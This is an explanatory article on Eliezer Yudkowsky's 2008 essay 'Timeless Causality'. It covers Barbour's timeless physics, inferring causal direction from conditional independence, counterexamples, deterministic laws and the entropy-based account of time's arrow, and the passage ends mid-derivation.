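# Yudkowsky's "Timeless Causality" (2008): cause and effect without time

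## What problem was "Timeless Causality" written to solve?

"Timeless Causality" is an essay that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, published on the blog Overcoming Bias on 29 May 2008. In it he provisionally accepts the British physicist Julian Barbour's proposal that the basic laws of physics need no time variable, and he argues that cause and effect can exist without one. He holds that the relations among the parts of the universe make one thing a cause and another its effect, regardless of which came first in time.

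The essay is part of a long series of posts on quantum mechanics that began on 9 April 2008, according to the guide *The Quantum Physics Sequence*. Yudkowsky explained Barbour's proposal on 27 May in "Timeless Physics" and praised its elegance a day later in "Timeless Beauty", but in "Timeless Causality" he disagrees with Barbour.

### Taking the t out of physics

In a universe of three particles, A, B and C, the particles form a triangle at any instant, described by the distances AB, BC and CA. In a space with one axis for each distance, a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5 is a single point. Physicists call such a point a configuration, meaning a complete arrangement of all the particles, and call the whole space configuration space. Barbour (1999), in *The End of Time*, an interview with the website Edge, describes the three-particle version as a pyramid. All three particles coincide at its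 tip, they lie in a line on its faces, and two of them coincide along its edges. Points outside the pyramid don't represent possible arrangements, since no triangle has sides 1, 1 and 5, for example. With N particles in ordinary space, the number of coordinates rises to 3N − 6, so the configuration space of the real universe is enormous, but each point is still one arrangement of everything in it.

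In quantum mechanics the state of the universe is a cloud over this space. Every configuration r has a complex number attached, its amplitude, and the function that supplies these numbers is the wavefunction, ψ. Standard theory lets the cloud churn, so the wavefunction depends on time as well, and the Schrödinger equation fixes its rate of change:

iħ ∂ψ(r,t)/∂t = Ĥψ(r,t)

Here ħ is a constant of nature and Ĥ, the Hamiltonian, is the mathematical operation that represents total energy.

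Yudkowsky (2008), in *Timeless Physics*, argues that the t is redundant. People learn the time from watches, from the positions of the stars and from their own memories, and all of these are arrangements of particles, so they are already part of r. The universe is also expanding, and r never repeats itself. A full description of the configuration therefore already fixes "when" it is, and ψ(r,t) can shrink to ψ(r). The equation that used to describe how the cloud changes becomes a rule for how amplitudes at neighbouring configurations fit together. (He adds a thought experiment in the same spirit: if everything in the universe stopped for ten million years and then resumed, nobody could ever detect it, so it is unclear what the ten million years would have consisted of.)

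This derivation is loose. At any one moment the cloud covers many configurations, and the clouds for two moments can overlap. A configuration r in the overlap has had two different amplitudes, and the argument includes no rule for merging them. Yudkowsky writes only that a unique function of r and t is "pretty much" a unique function of r.

Expansion also matters less to Yudkowsky's argument than it seems to. He needs the whole of r never to recur, and expansion is just one reason to believe that. Physicists do use the size of the universe as an internal clock in simple models, as *Time as a Cosmological Phenomenon* (2025) describes, but such a clock fails if the universe ever shrinks again. Barontini (2025), in *Testing the problem of time with cold atoms*, reproduced this difficulty in a laboratory analogue. About 24,000 ultracold rubidium atoms moved into one half of a trap, spread out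 and fell back. The centre of the cloud passed the same positions going out and coming back, so its position could not be used to date the events. Barontini instead built a clock from the entropy exchanged between the two halves, and it put the measurements in broadly the right order. Similarly, a universe that grew and then shrank would have the same size twice, but its fossils and diaries would presumably differ between the two times.

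Physicists have a better reason to take timelessness seriously. When they apply the usual recipe for building a quantum theory to general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, they get the Wheeler–DeWitt equation, ĤΨ = 0, which has no time derivative. In *Physical Coherence and Time's Emergence*, Chua (2026) sorts the responses into three groups. Some physicists look for a hidden time variable. Others accept that time does not exist at the basic level but try to derive it at a higher one, which is the most common view. Eliminativists hold that time is in some sense an illusion, and Chua names Barbour as the view's most prominent defender.

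The proposal was speculative in 2008 and still is. Yudkowsky warned at the start of "Timeless Physics" that the idea had no experimental proof and was not standard physics, and Barbour had conceded in 1999 that he saw no direct way to test it.

Barbour has since backed away from two ideas that Yudkowsky borrowed. In *Gravity Without Absolutes*, Barbour and Lourenço (2026) describe configurations by shape alone, without size, because nothing outside the universe could serve as a ruler. They call Barbour's old hope that the pyramid would explain the appearance of time "sadly misguided", since a pyramid that opens out from a point of zero size assumes absolute size. They instead order shapes by "variety", a measure of how clustered the particles are. A shape's "age" is its variety minus the lowest variety its particles could have. Yudkowsky's line about a universe that gets a little bigger at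 every instant would need rewording, though a version that used variety might serve him equally well.

The second, deeper retreat is in a companion paper, *An Alternative to Quantum Theory* (2026), where Barbour and Lourenço ask whether physics can do without wavefunctions entirely. They stress that they have not derived quantum mechanics this way. In both papers they want correlation to replace causation in explanations, which is close to the opposite of Yudkowsky's aim. Other researchers are still developing Barbour's earlier ideas. *An account of the arrow of time when scale is surplus* (2025), for instance, formally defines his "Janus point", a state from which two arrows of time point in opposite directions.

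### Where is the experience?

If nothing ever changes, why people see things move needs explaining. In Barbour's picture, all that exists are what he calls Nows. A Now is one configuration taken as a complete instant, including any experience it contains. Some Nows are "time capsules", static arrangements that look like consistent records of a past, as rock strata do. A brain could be a time capsule too. When someone watches a ball fly past, a single configuration of the brain might encode several positions of the ball at once, and together these would create the impression of motion. Barbour offered this tentatively, noting that he had no expertise in neuroscience. The 2026 version still compares brain configurations to the frames of a film, and Barbour and Lourenço write that how still frames would produce an experience of change remains unexplained.

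Yudkowsky does not believe that a brain with every particle fixed in place experiences anything. He presents this as an intuition, and finds it more natural to link consciousness to how a brain changes than to the brain as an object. The intuition conflicts with the idea that each Now is complete in itself, which implies that removing all of a Now's neighbours in configuration space would leave the experience in it unchanged. Yudkowsky wants a mind to be a computation, in which one state depends on another according to a rule. A single configuration cannot contain that dependence, so the computation has to lie in the links between configurations.

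Those links need a direction. Suppose a man on a cliff keeps throwing rocks into a canyon, and each time there is a crash a few seconds later. The correlation between throws and crashes is symmetrical, so it doesn't show which causes which. Observers conclude that the throw causes the crash because the throw comes first. Yudkowsky has given up time order, so if he wants computation back, he must find another way to tell a cause from its effect.

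### What a causal arrow means

Yudkowsky draws on the theory of causal graphs, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl did much to develop. A causal graph is a diagram in which each variable is a node and arrows run from causes to their direct effects.

A barometer's needle and storms are correlated even though neither causes the other. Low air pressure lowers the needle and brings storms, so the graph has one arrow from pressure to needle and another from pressure to storm. Suppose the pressure is low on 30 per cent of days. Storms come on 80 per cent of low-pressure days and 10 per cent of the others, and the needle shows the pressure correctly nine times in ten, with errors that have nothing to do with storms. Storms then occur on 31 per cent of all days, but on about 66 per cent of the days when the needle reads low.

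Someone who already knows that the pressure is low can ignore the needle, since the chance of a storm is 80 per cent whatever it reads:

P(storm | pressure, needle) = P(storm | pressure)

That is conditional independence: once some facts are known, learning one variable tells nothing more about another. The common cause, pressure, "screens off" the needle from the storm. The graph encodes this by splitting the joint probability into one factor for each node, given the causes that point at it:

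P(pressure, needle, storm) = P(pressure) × P(needle | pressure) × P(storm | pressure)

Now suppose somebody pushes the needle down with a finger. In the graph, this intervention sets the needle variable to "low" and cuts the arrows leading into it, which removes the factor P(needle | pressure) and leaves the other factors unchanged. The chance of a storm goes back to 31 per cent, because pushing the needle doesn't affect the weather and its low position is no longer evidence of a storm. This kind of intervention is a calculation on the model, so it makes sense even for a system that no one could reach into and change, such as the universe as a whole.

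None of these definitions mentions time. Yudkowsky argues that patterns of conditional independence alone can show which way to draw an arrow, though in daily life people usually decide by asking what happened earlier.

### From causes to a person

Once he has recovered cause and effect, Yudkowsky hopes to show that the relations between amplitudes in neighbouring regions of configuration space could carry out a computation. He would then require such a computation before accepting that a region contains anyone's Now. The same causal relations might explain why a person anticipates one future experience and not another. It seems to him that some real connection makes him more likely to wake up tomorrow as Eliezer Yudkowsky than as Britney Spears.

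Yudkowsky's confidence drops as the chain gets longer. He introduces "computation" and "consciousness" with the remark "whatever those are". He admits that he cannot formulate the idea of anticipation consistently, that it may be naive, and that he is keeping it until something less confusing turns up. One reader challenged this idea by arguing that if he woke up as Britney Spears, he would have her memories and everything else of hers, so it is hard to say what the unlikely event is supposed to be. That objection seems right as far as it goes, and the essay doesn't answer it. Yudkowsky offers a worked argument only for the first link, from timeless physics to causation.

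Another reader asked what was left to abolish, since if A causes B, then surely A comes before B, which brings time back under another name. Yudkowsky holds that there is still no t coordinate and no present moment that moves across the universe. One configuration can cause another without being in its past. A causal order preserves something like sequence, but it has no durations.

Yudkowsky (2008) applied the idea in a sequel, *Timeless Identity*, published on 3 June 2008. It begins with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a scanner on Earth destroys a traveller's body while recording it, and a machine on Mars builds an exact replica from new matter. The puzzle is whether the person on Mars is the traveller or a copy of someone who died. Yudkowsky replies that "new matter" is meaningless here because, in quantum mechanics, particles of the same kind have no individual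 identities, so there is no fact about which electrons are the originals. Since a person can't persist by keeping the same atoms, he suggests that they persist through causal continuity, in which the later pattern of synapses depends on the earlier one. *Timeless Causality* matters to his argument because it allows causal continuity to exist even if physics has no time variable t.

The sequel also corrects his earlier diagrams, which showed separate nodes joined by separate arrows. Physics is continuous, so there is no "next" configuration for an arrow to reach. He replaces the chain with a "directional braid", a continuous strand of interactions through configuration space that has a causal direction along its whole length. One Now would occupy one stretch of the braid and a later Now another, though he is unsure whether to draw the two stretches overlapping.

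From this he draws a practical conclusion about cryonics, the preservation of bodies at very low temperature in the hope of later revival. If identity lies in the causal dependence of later states on earlier ones, then fifty years in liquid nitrogen is only a very long version of the gap between one firing of a neuron and the next. He therefore urges readers to sign up. The inference also requires that freezing preserve enough of the brain's structure to work from, and timeless physics has no bearing on that. The argument doesn't need timelessness either, because anyone who holds that causal continuity makes a person the same over time can reason the same way while accepting that time is real.

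### Could a file be conscious?

Readers raised a more awkward objection as soon as the essay appeared. If the universe is static and still contains minds, then nobody needs to *run* a simulation to create conscious beings. Storing a complete description of their history in a computer's memory, or writing it on paper, would be enough.

One defender answered that somebody would first have to compute the history, and the causal relations would exist in that computation. But a memory filled at random could, by an extraordinary coincidence, hold the same description without anyone having computed it. Another reader concluded that, on that view, a sufficiently large integer is full of conscious beings. The defender replied that random bits are independent, so no bit is 1 *because* another is 0, and the memory would hold the right pattern without any causation. Years later, someone added that a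 string of bits depicts a particular history only under some scheme for reading it, and the string doesn't determine which scheme to use.

The point about random bits is good, but it creates a problem for Yudkowsky. It rules out causation in the lucky file because of how the file came about, and Barbour's universe did not come about at all. No process computed one configuration from the one beside it. Any causal relations in such a universe must come from the laws that relate neighbouring amplitudes. If a law is simply a regularity in the pattern, the file contains the same regularity. The universe and the file differ if laws also determine what *would* have been different, because changing one bit of a stored file leaves every other bit as it was. The case against conscious files depends on this second view of laws, but the essay does not settle which view is right.

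In the later *Causal Universes*, Yudkowsky imagines a computer that simulates a world, saves its state every nanosecond, and at nine o'clock reloads the copy from eight. He counts the halt in processing at nine as the death of everyone in the abandoned world, so he seems to think they need a running process, not just saved states, to stay alive. But that computer runs in its own linear time, and a timeless universe has no such time for a process to run in.

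## How can the direction of cause and effect be found without a clock?

Yudkowsky poses the question as a puzzle about data. Someone records two variables, 1 and 2, at regular intervals and lays the results out along a track, but forgets to mark which end came first. At each step, the old values of both variables generate a new value for variable 1, with some chance involved, and then separately generate a new value for variable 2. The analyst knows this rule but not the probabilities. The analyst takes any three neighbouring slices of the track, called L, M and R (left, middle and right), and has to work out whether causation runs from L to R or from R to L. M1 is the value of variable 1 in the middle slice, R2 the value of variable 2 in the right slice, and so on.

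Counting which values occur next to each other doesn't reveal the direction of cause and effect, because correlation is as symmetrical here as it was for the rocks and the crashes. An asymmetric pattern doesn't reveal it either. Suppose R2 is + every time M1 is +, but M1 is sometimes − when R2 is +. These counts fit a law under which M1 produces R2, but they also fit a law running the other way, under which M1 can be + only if R2 is +, and even then only sometimes. To choose between the two, the analyst would have to assume that causes determine their effects more strictly than effects determine their causes, and nothing in the puzzle supports that assumption.

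Correlations within a single slice are even less useful. Bhandari (2026) proves in *Measuring the Arrow of Time* that linear systems with quite different directions of influence can have identical same-moment correlations, so collecting more such data would not help.

### The test

Yudkowsky's solution is to look at how M1 and M2 relate to each other once the analyst knows one of the neighbouring slices. Suppose causation runs from left to right. The values in L generate M1 and M2 separately, so

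P(M1, M2 | L1, L2) = P(M1 | L1, L2) × P(M2 | L1, L2)

and dividing both sides by P(M1 | L1, L2) gives

P(M2 | M1, L1, L2) = P(M2 | L1, L2)

The left slice screens off M1 from M2. For the right slice, Bayes' theorem gives

P(M1, M2 | R1, R2) = P(M1, M2) × P(R1, R2 | M1, M2) / P(R1, R2)

Here M1 and M2 are tangled together twice. They share causes in L, which the analyst no longer holds fixed, and they also acted together to produce R. In general the expression won't split into one part for M1 and another for M2, so

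P(M2 | M1, R1, R2) ≠ P(M2 | R1, R2)

If causation ran from right to left, the equality would hold for R and fail for L. An analyst with enough slices can check both and determine which way causation runs.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with two young siblings, Alpha and Betty, who throw rocks at a neighbour's window when their parents are out of town. Say the parents are away half the time. When they are away, each child throws a rock with probability 1/2, independently of the other. When they are home, neither does, and any throw breaks the window. The chance that Betty threw a rock is then:

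| What is known | Alpha's behaviour unknown | Alpha threw | Alpha did not throw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Parents away | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Window broken | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The 2/3 is the chance that Betty threw (1/4) divided by the chance that the window broke (1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8). If the window is broken and Alpha is innocent, Betty must have done it. If Alpha did it, the broken window is no further evidence against Betty, so the probability that she threw drops back to 1/2.

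If the labels were removed from thousands of days of these records, the two children's columns would still become independent once the parents' column is known, and stay dependent when the window's column is known. The parents therefore belong on the side of the causes.

*Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* (Janzing and Schölkopf, 2008), dated a month before the essay, sets out the general rule behind this, which statisticians call d-separation. Learning a common cause makes its effects independent of each other, as with the barometer and the storm. Learning a common effect does the reverse, because two variables with nothing else in common are independent only until someone learns that effect or something it causes, directly or indirectly.

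### What the test takes for granted

The derivation assumes that each new value arises separately, with no direct influence between M1 and M2. The law must also involve chance, because under a bijective law either neighbouring slice would completely determine the middle one, and both comparisons would come out equal. The slices must include every common cause of the variables in them. Finally, two sources of dependence must not happen to cancel exactly. Janzing and Schölkopf defend this last assumption by pointing out that exact cancellation has probability zero if the probabilities for each variable are drawn independently from a continuous range.

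One commenter soon produced a case where the test gives the wrong answer. On Monday a householder buys two windows of equal mass, the largest that the money in two bank accounts can buy. The balances are L1 and L2, and the masses of the windows are M1 and M2. On Tuesday vandals break both windows, leaving a mass R1 of glass inside the house and R2 outside. Causation runs from the money to the windows to the fragments. But the size of the windows also depends on the price of glass, so M1 helps predict M2 even when the balances are known. Once R1 and R2 are known, M1 adds nothing, because M2 equals (R1 + R2)/2. The test therefore implies that the broken glass caused the bank balances.

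Another reader called this cheating because M1 and M2 are always equal. The commenter asked whether it would still be cheating if one window had to be twice as heavy as the other, and the result would in fact be the same. The example fails because a single decision sets both masses, so they don't arise separately, and the price of glass is a hidden common cause. The independence on the right is also an accident of arithmetic, because no chance enters between the windows and the total mass of glass, and the total happens to determine each window's mass.

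The example can be repaired by including the price of glass in the left slice and letting manufacturing errors change the mass of each window slightly and independently. The left slice now screens off one window from the other. The fragments still give the total mass but no longer determine the mass of each window, so M2 can be found by subtracting M1 from the total. The test now correctly gives the direction as left to right. (With the price included but no manufacturing errors, both comparisons come out equal and the test gives no answer.) The counterexample therefore shows that a broken assumption can produce a clear but wrong answer, and that the analyst can't tell from the result that it is wrong. It doesn't refute the test.

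A defender of the essay thought it should always be possible to redescribe a system so that nothing in a slice depends directly on anything else in the same slice. Nobody showed how, and continuous time makes it harder. If the analyst has only every second slice, the missing ones contain common causes of M1 and M2, and L no longer screens them off. A continuous process always has missing slices, however closely the sampled ones are spaced. Moving them closer together may not be enough, because in a simple linear model of continuous random motion, the unwanted dependence on the cause side and the dependence on the effect side that the test needs both shrink in proportion to the gap.

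### Processes with no direction to find

The test also gives no answer if the two variables never affect each other. They then form separate chains, so knowing M1 doesn't help predict M2, whichever neighbour is known, and both comparisons come out equal. Looking along a single chain doesn't help, because L → M → R and R → M → L both imply that L and R are independent given M. Janzing and Schölkopf count this as a basic limit of such methods, which often leave a large class of graphs that fit equally well.

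A less obvious failure occurs when the variables do interact. Suppose two flags are each up or down every day, with a separate random draw setting each one. The probability that a flag is up today is 0.8 if both were up yesterday, 0.5 if they differed, and 0.2 if both were down. In the long run, both flags are up on 25 days in 82, both are down on another 25, and each of the two mixed arrangements occurs on 16.

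This process has a property called detailed balance: for any two states x and y, the step from x to y happens as often as the step from y to x,

P(x) × P(x → y) = P(y) × P(y → x)

For example, "both up" followed by "only the first up" has probability 25/82 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 4/82, and the reverse has probability 16/82 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 4/82. Neighbouring slices therefore have the same joint distribution in either direction. Someone who knows that both flags are up tomorrow should give each flag an independent 0.8 chance of being up today, just as if both had been up yesterday. Both comparisons come out equal, even though each flag affects the other.

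Shared causes make the flags tend to agree, but knowing their joint effect pushes the probabilities towards disagreement by exactly the same amount, so the two influences cancel. The argument that such coincidences have probability zero is weak here, because physicists expect detailed balance in ordinary systems at thermal equilibrium. The probabilities in those systems do not seem to be set independently of one another.

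### Whose variables?

Pearl used the term "statistical time" for an ordering of variables that fits the pattern of independence among them. This ordering usually agrees with physical time, and Pearl suggests in *Causality* that the agreement may be "a byproduct of the human choice of linguistic primitives" rather than a feature of the physical world. He and Thomas Verma had speculated that evolution favoured concepts that help people predict the future over ones that help them explain the past.

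In a small example, each new x is half the old x plus a random push, and each new y is half the old x plus half the old y plus a push of its own. The pushes are independent and normally distributed with variance 1. Once the process has settled, the correlation between x and y in the middle slice is zero given the left slice and about −0.08 given the right slice, so the test correctly finds that cause runs from left to right.

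Replacing y with w = y + x/10 reverses the test's result, even though the process hasn't changed. The pair (x, w) carries the same information as (x, y), but the correlation between x and w is about 0.10 given the left slice and exactly zero given the right one.

The push on x also enters w, so x and w don't arise separately, but an analyst without a clock can't see this. The records fit a forward law with independent pushes on x and y just as well as they fit a backward law with independent pushes on x and w. Assuming that variables arise separately means assuming that one has already found the right variables. A physicist might prefer variables that describe separate places, which seems reasonable, but that preference comes from physics, not from the pattern of independence. *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) uses a different formal method to infer time order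 from independence, with sets written as Cartesian products in place of causal graphs.

### Tests on real records

Researchers have since tried to recover the direction of real time series, mostly with a different kind of asymmetry that works even for one variable. For example, a series can start at a number between 0 and 1, with each new value equal to half the old one, plus 1/2 if a coin lands heads. Forwards, the random part is independent of the old value. Backwards, the best straight-line prediction of the earlier value from the later one has the same slope, but the later value completely determines the error. Only heads gives a value above 1/2, so the coin toss, and therefore the exact earlier value, can be calculated from the later one.

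Peters, Janzing and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting the Direction of Causal Time Series*, proved a general version for series in which each value is a weighted sum of earlier values and random shocks. The shocks can be independent of the preceding values in both directions only if they are Gaussian. Their algorithm fits a model in each direction and picks the direction in which the errors are independent. It gives no answer if both directions pass or both fail. They tested it on recordings of electrical brain activity, cutting five seconds from each of 118 channels into ten pieces to make 1,180 series. With the best settings, 82 per cent of its decisions were correct, but it left many series undecided. The pieces all came from one person's brain during the same five seconds, so they are much weaker evidence than 1,180 unrelated series would be.

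Lopez-Paz, Muandet and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a Learning Theory of Cause-Effect Inference*, reached 82.66 per cent on the same recordings without assuming any particular model of the series. They trained a classifier on 10,000 other series whose direction was already known. The result is less relevant to Yudkowsky's puzzle because labelling the training examples required a clock.

Bauer, Schölkopf and Peters (2016), in *The Arrow of Time in Multivariate Time Series*, extended the 2009 theorem to several variables at once. They tested their method on quarterly economic growth in Britain, Canada and the United States from 1980 to 2011. It could not determine the time direction of the data from any one country, but it found the correct direction from all three together. A coin toss would have a 50% chance of getting that single result right. On daily returns for 50 NASDAQ stocks, in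 groups of various sizes, the method never gave a direction. Bauer and his co-authors see this as a strength, because the model fitted the stock data badly.

The experiments support the broader idea that some records contain evidence of their own direction, but they don't directly test Yudkowsky's method. The process with x and y has Gaussian pushes, so Bauer and colleagues' method can't find its direction, while the L-M-R test can if the analyst has the right variables. The coin process has only one variable, so the L-M-R test can't be applied to it.

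More recent work mostly tests whether a record differs from its reversal, which is easier than finding which way it ran. A film of a wheel turning clockwise differs from the same film played backwards, but a wheel can turn either way, so the difference doesn't show which version is the original. Dalle Nogare and Fulcher (2025), in *Identifying statistical indicators of temporal asymmetry using a data-driven approach*, ran more than 6,000 statistics on simulated data from 35 systems, 20 of them irreversible. For each irreversible system at least one statistic could detect the asymmetry, but no single statistic worked for all of them. They scored the size of the change under reversal and ignored its sign, so their results don't pick out the forward version. Bhandari found that Granger causality, a common test of whether one series helps to predict another, gave a positive result in every sample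 from an exactly reversible system, so a series can pass this test even when the record has no direction.

People also make mistakes at this. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) draws on an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips, once forwards and once backwards. They misjudged 39 per cent of the reversed clips but only 9 per cent of the forward ones. They did worst on back-and-forth motion, with 61 per cent correct, compared with 81 to 85 per cent for most other kinds. This fits the flags example, since motion that looks much the same both ways gives few clues to its direction.

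### From a direction to a cause

Even a correct direction in time may not be a causal direction. Bhandari describes three stock markets that respond to the same news but close at different hours. The last market's closing price reflects news that won't affect the first market's closing price until the next day, so the prices have a clear order. But no market influences another, and changing one price by hand would not change the other two. *YoCausal* (2026) separates temporal direction from causal direction in a test for AI models that generate video. Reversing a clip of a cruising car gets only the direction of time wrong, while reversing a clip of a hammer shattering a vase also swaps cause and effect. The score is the extra improbability a model assigns to the second kind of reversed clip.

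A critic later raised a similar objection in a discussion with Yudkowsky, arguing that patterns of independence summarise what people observe and don't by themselves show what would happen if somebody intervened, which is what a causal claim is about. To infer causes from these patterns, a researcher must assume that the effects of interventions would follow the arrows in the graph, and should then test that assumption. The critic's example was a study of proteins that affect one another in cells. The researchers inferred a network from data, then used an RNA molecule to change the level of one protein. They confirmed that the protein below it in the network changed and the one above it did not.

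*The Case for Time in Causal DAGs* (2025) argues that researchers should treat causal order as background knowledge instead of trying to discover it. Without that knowledge, they can't be sure that a loop-free causal graph of their variables even exists. In a timeless universe, nobody starts with that knowledge.

Yudkowsky replied to the critic that he did not want interventions in his basic account, because nothing reaches into the universe from outside. He sees an experiment as another causal process inside the universe, one that connects some random numbers to the thing under study. He also said that he had never tried to reduce causal arrows to similarities between things, and that for now he treated the arrows as basic. If the arrows are basic, the pattern in L, M and R is evidence of an arrow, not what an arrow consists of. The flags then don't refute his view, since causation could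 be present there even though the test can't find its direction. But the test also can't derive causation from a universe without time, because at best it detects arrows that Yudkowsky has already assumed are there.

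## Does the argument hold for deterministic physics?

Yudkowsky concedes in the essay that the argument doesn't hold for deterministic physics, at least not directly. His test on L, M and R depends on chance, but the law relating amplitudes in Barbour's universe is deterministic. The test fails completely for a bijective law, under which each state has exactly one successor and one predecessor.

Two lamps are enough to show why. At each step, lamp 1 takes the old setting of lamp 2, and lamp 2 comes on if exactly one of the lamps was on before. If 01 stands for "lamp 1 off, lamp 2 on", the lamps go round in a cycle:

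01 → 11 → 10 → 01

If both lamps are off, they stay off. M must be 11 when L is 01, and also when R is 10. An analyst who knows either L or R therefore learns nothing more about lamp 2 by looking at lamp 1, so the two comparisons give the same result. Playing the record backwards doesn't help, because the reversed sequence follows the same rule with the lamps' names swapped.

Intervening doesn't reveal a direction either. Suppose someone sets the middle state, M, to 00 by hand. We can then apply the law rightwards, which changes R to 00 and leaves L alone, or leftwards, which changes L to 00 and leaves R alone. The law fails between L and M in the first case, and between M and R in the second. Choosing where it fails amounts to choosing the direction of causation, and the law provides no basis for that choice.

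One commenter thought that some deterministic laws have a natural direction. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by fixed rules, several different boards can lead to the same next board, so a board determines what comes after it but not what came before. For bijective laws, under which each state also has exactly one possible predecessor, the commenter suggested comparing the size of the neighbourhood needed to work out a cell's next state with the size needed to work out its previous one. That might work for some invented laws, but it is unlikely to help with the real universe, because the known laws of physics look the same in both directions once particles are swapped for their mirror-image antiparticles.

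Barbour's universe also differs from the lamps more than this suggests. Any solution for the lamps would still need translating into timeless physics, because a bijective law links successive states and a static wavefunction has none.

### Colonies beyond the horizon

Yudkowsky replaces the test with a thought experiment. Humanity colonizes distant superclusters (huge groups of galaxies), and the accelerating expansion of the universe then carries the colonies too far apart for light ever to pass between them again. If both colonies still speak English, nobody should be puzzled, because both came from Earth.

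Suppose explorers reach a supercluster billions of light years away and meet a ship arriving from the other side of the universe. Its crew evolved on a different Earth, but they are genetically compatible with humans and speak English. This would be astonishing, because no light from either Earth could have reached the other, and no region could have sent light to both.

Regions that share a past but no future often resemble each other, while those that share only a future don't. An observer with no clock who found two similar regions could therefore work out which direction of causation gives them a common source, and draw the arrows outwards from it. Yudkowsky calls such a similarity "at least highly suggestive". The method works only for regions too far apart to affect each other, since otherwise either one might have caused the resemblance.

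The reasoning is the same as with the barometer and the storm, on a much larger scale, and it depends on probability in the same way. Yudkowsky says that he lacks the skill to turn the probabilistic theorems into deterministic ones, and that by calling some similarities "surprising" he has "secretly imported a probabilistic view".

A further problem is that a reversible law also allows the history of the two colonies to run backwards, with two English-speaking civilisations starting out of contact and converging on a single planet. Something other than the law must therefore explain why nobody sees such things.

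### What Pearl's essay supports

Yudkowsky also cites Pearl's essay "Why I Am Only a Half-Bayesian", saying that Pearl regards causal arrows as more fundamental than the correlations they produce. If Pearl is right, Yudkowsky argues, a bijective law could have arrows too.

Pearl's claim there is narrower. *The following quote from Judea Pearl is far more eloquent* (2013) quotes him as writing that "the bulk of human knowledge is organized around causal, not probabilistic relationships". His examples include "mud does not cause rain". The probability calculus can express that mud and rain go together, but it can't express that making mud won't bring rain. This is a point about what people know and the language they need to express it, and it doesn't imply that physics contains causal arrows. Pearl has also written that causality disappears from a model of the entire universe because nobody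 is left outside to intervene, whereas Yudkowsky needs causality to remain in such a model.

Pearl's position also counts against inferring causal arrows from data alone. A commenter in the online discussion *causation probability and objectivity* quotes him as saying that every causal conclusion rests on a causal assumption that observational studies can't test. In Yudkowsky's puzzle, that assumption is the rule that old values separately generate new ones.

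Still, Pearl's mathematics helps Yudkowsky in a way that the half-Bayesian essay doesn't, because it allows causal arrows in a deterministic system. In Pearl's models, each variable is a fixed function of its causes and of background factors that the modeller has left out. Chance comes in only through ignorance of those factors. The test fails on the lamps because their description is complete and has no background factors. It would fail on a complete description of the universe for the same reason.

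### The entropy objection

Physicists' standard explanation for why histories like the converging colonies don't occur relies on entropy. Entropy measures, roughly, how many microscopic arrangements would look the same on a large scale. A shattered cup has far more entropy than a whole one. The second law of thermodynamics states that the entropy of a closed system tends to rise, but the microscopic laws work equally well in both directions of time, so the rise must come from an unusual starting point. The Past Hypothesis is the assumption that the universe began with very low entropy.

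On this view, Yudkowsky's causal asymmetry follows from the low-entropy beginning and requires no separate causal arrows. *Causality in Physics* (2026) takes this position, describing causality as emerging from symmetric laws, a low-entropy past and a coarse-grained description, one that ignores microscopic detail. *On stochastic realism and CP bias in diffractive dissociations* (2026) makes the related point that symmetric laws can't by themselves forbid a low-entropy future.

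*Two Types of Temporal Symmetry in the Laws of Nature* (2025) considers a universe whose entropy is low at both ends of time and highest halfway between them. A causal order emerges without the assumption that causes come before effects, but it points away from the nearer end, so inhabitants of the two halves would disagree about which way causation runs.

Yudkowsky knew the standard argument and was not persuaded. He found it hard to see how a universe with a high-entropy beginning and a low-entropy end could produce the same pattern of similar and dissimilar regions. He reasoned that a computer can work out the history from a low-entropy beginning step by step, using only local rules. To get a low-entropy ending, he argued, it would have to simulate a vast number of universes and discard all but a tiny fraction.

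If 100 gas particles move freely in a box, a randomly chosen starting state has about one chance in 2¹⁰⁰ of putting all of them in the left half at a given later moment. Finding such a state by trial and error would take around 10³⁰ attempts.

A commenter pointed out that much less computation is needed if one computes an ordinary history with a low-entropy beginning and then reverses the frames. Under a reversible law, this produces a lawful history with a low-entropy end from a single simulation. The search takes a lot of computation only if it has to start at the high-entropy end. Another commenter added that the computer is in a universe where the second law already holds. Throwing away failed simulations erases information, which releases entropy into the surroundings, so the procedure already depends on the arrow of time.

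The commenters seem right about how much computation is needed, but their trick has an odd consequence in a universe without time. If no moment comes first, a history and its reversal are the same object, and "beginning" and "end" are names for its two sides. Yudkowsky can then keep his arrows and say that they point away from the side from which local computation is easy. That is the low-entropy side, so entropy determines which way the arrows point.

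Yudkowsky later wrote something close to this. In footnote 37 of his paper on timeless decision theory, he asks why eggs break but never unbreak, given that no electron in the egg behaves differently when the film runs backwards. He answers that thermodynamics and a low-entropy past must together account for every large-scale difference people observe between the two directions of time, including the apparent collapse of quantum states. He doesn't mention the 2008 essay in the footnote or withdraw anything in it. But colonies that share a language are also a large-scale difference of this kind, so it is hard to see how they could still be evidence for arrows that don't depend on entropy.

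### How a reversible law can have a direction

Later work connecting causal inference to thermodynamics fills much of the gap Yudkowsky left. Janzing (2009), in *On the entropy production of time series with unidirectional linearity*, imagines an object that meets a new particle at each step under a reversible law. The particles are independent of one another before they meet the object, but generally not afterwards. That is why a model with independent shocks fits the object's record forwards but not backwards. Running the process in reverse would require particles that arrive already correlated in just the right way.

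The exception is again the Gaussian case, which Janzing interprets as thermal equilibrium. In that case the outgoing particles can also be independent, and the object's record looks the same in both directions, as it did with the two flags.

Janzing, Chaves and Schölkopf (2015), in *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law*, dispense with statistics. They measure the complexity K of a state by the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Two objects x and y share information to the extent that one program can print both more briefly than two separate programs could:

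I(x:y) = K(x) + K(y) − K(x,y)

This lets Yudkowsky define "surprising" without probabilities. Dictionaries from two unconnected Earths should share almost no information, so it would be surprising if they shared as much as two English dictionaries do.

Their central postulate is that a system's initial state s shares no information with the law D that acts on it. If D is bijective, it follows that complexity can't fall, apart from a small constant:

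K(s) = K(s | D) = K(D(s) | D) ≤ K(D(s))

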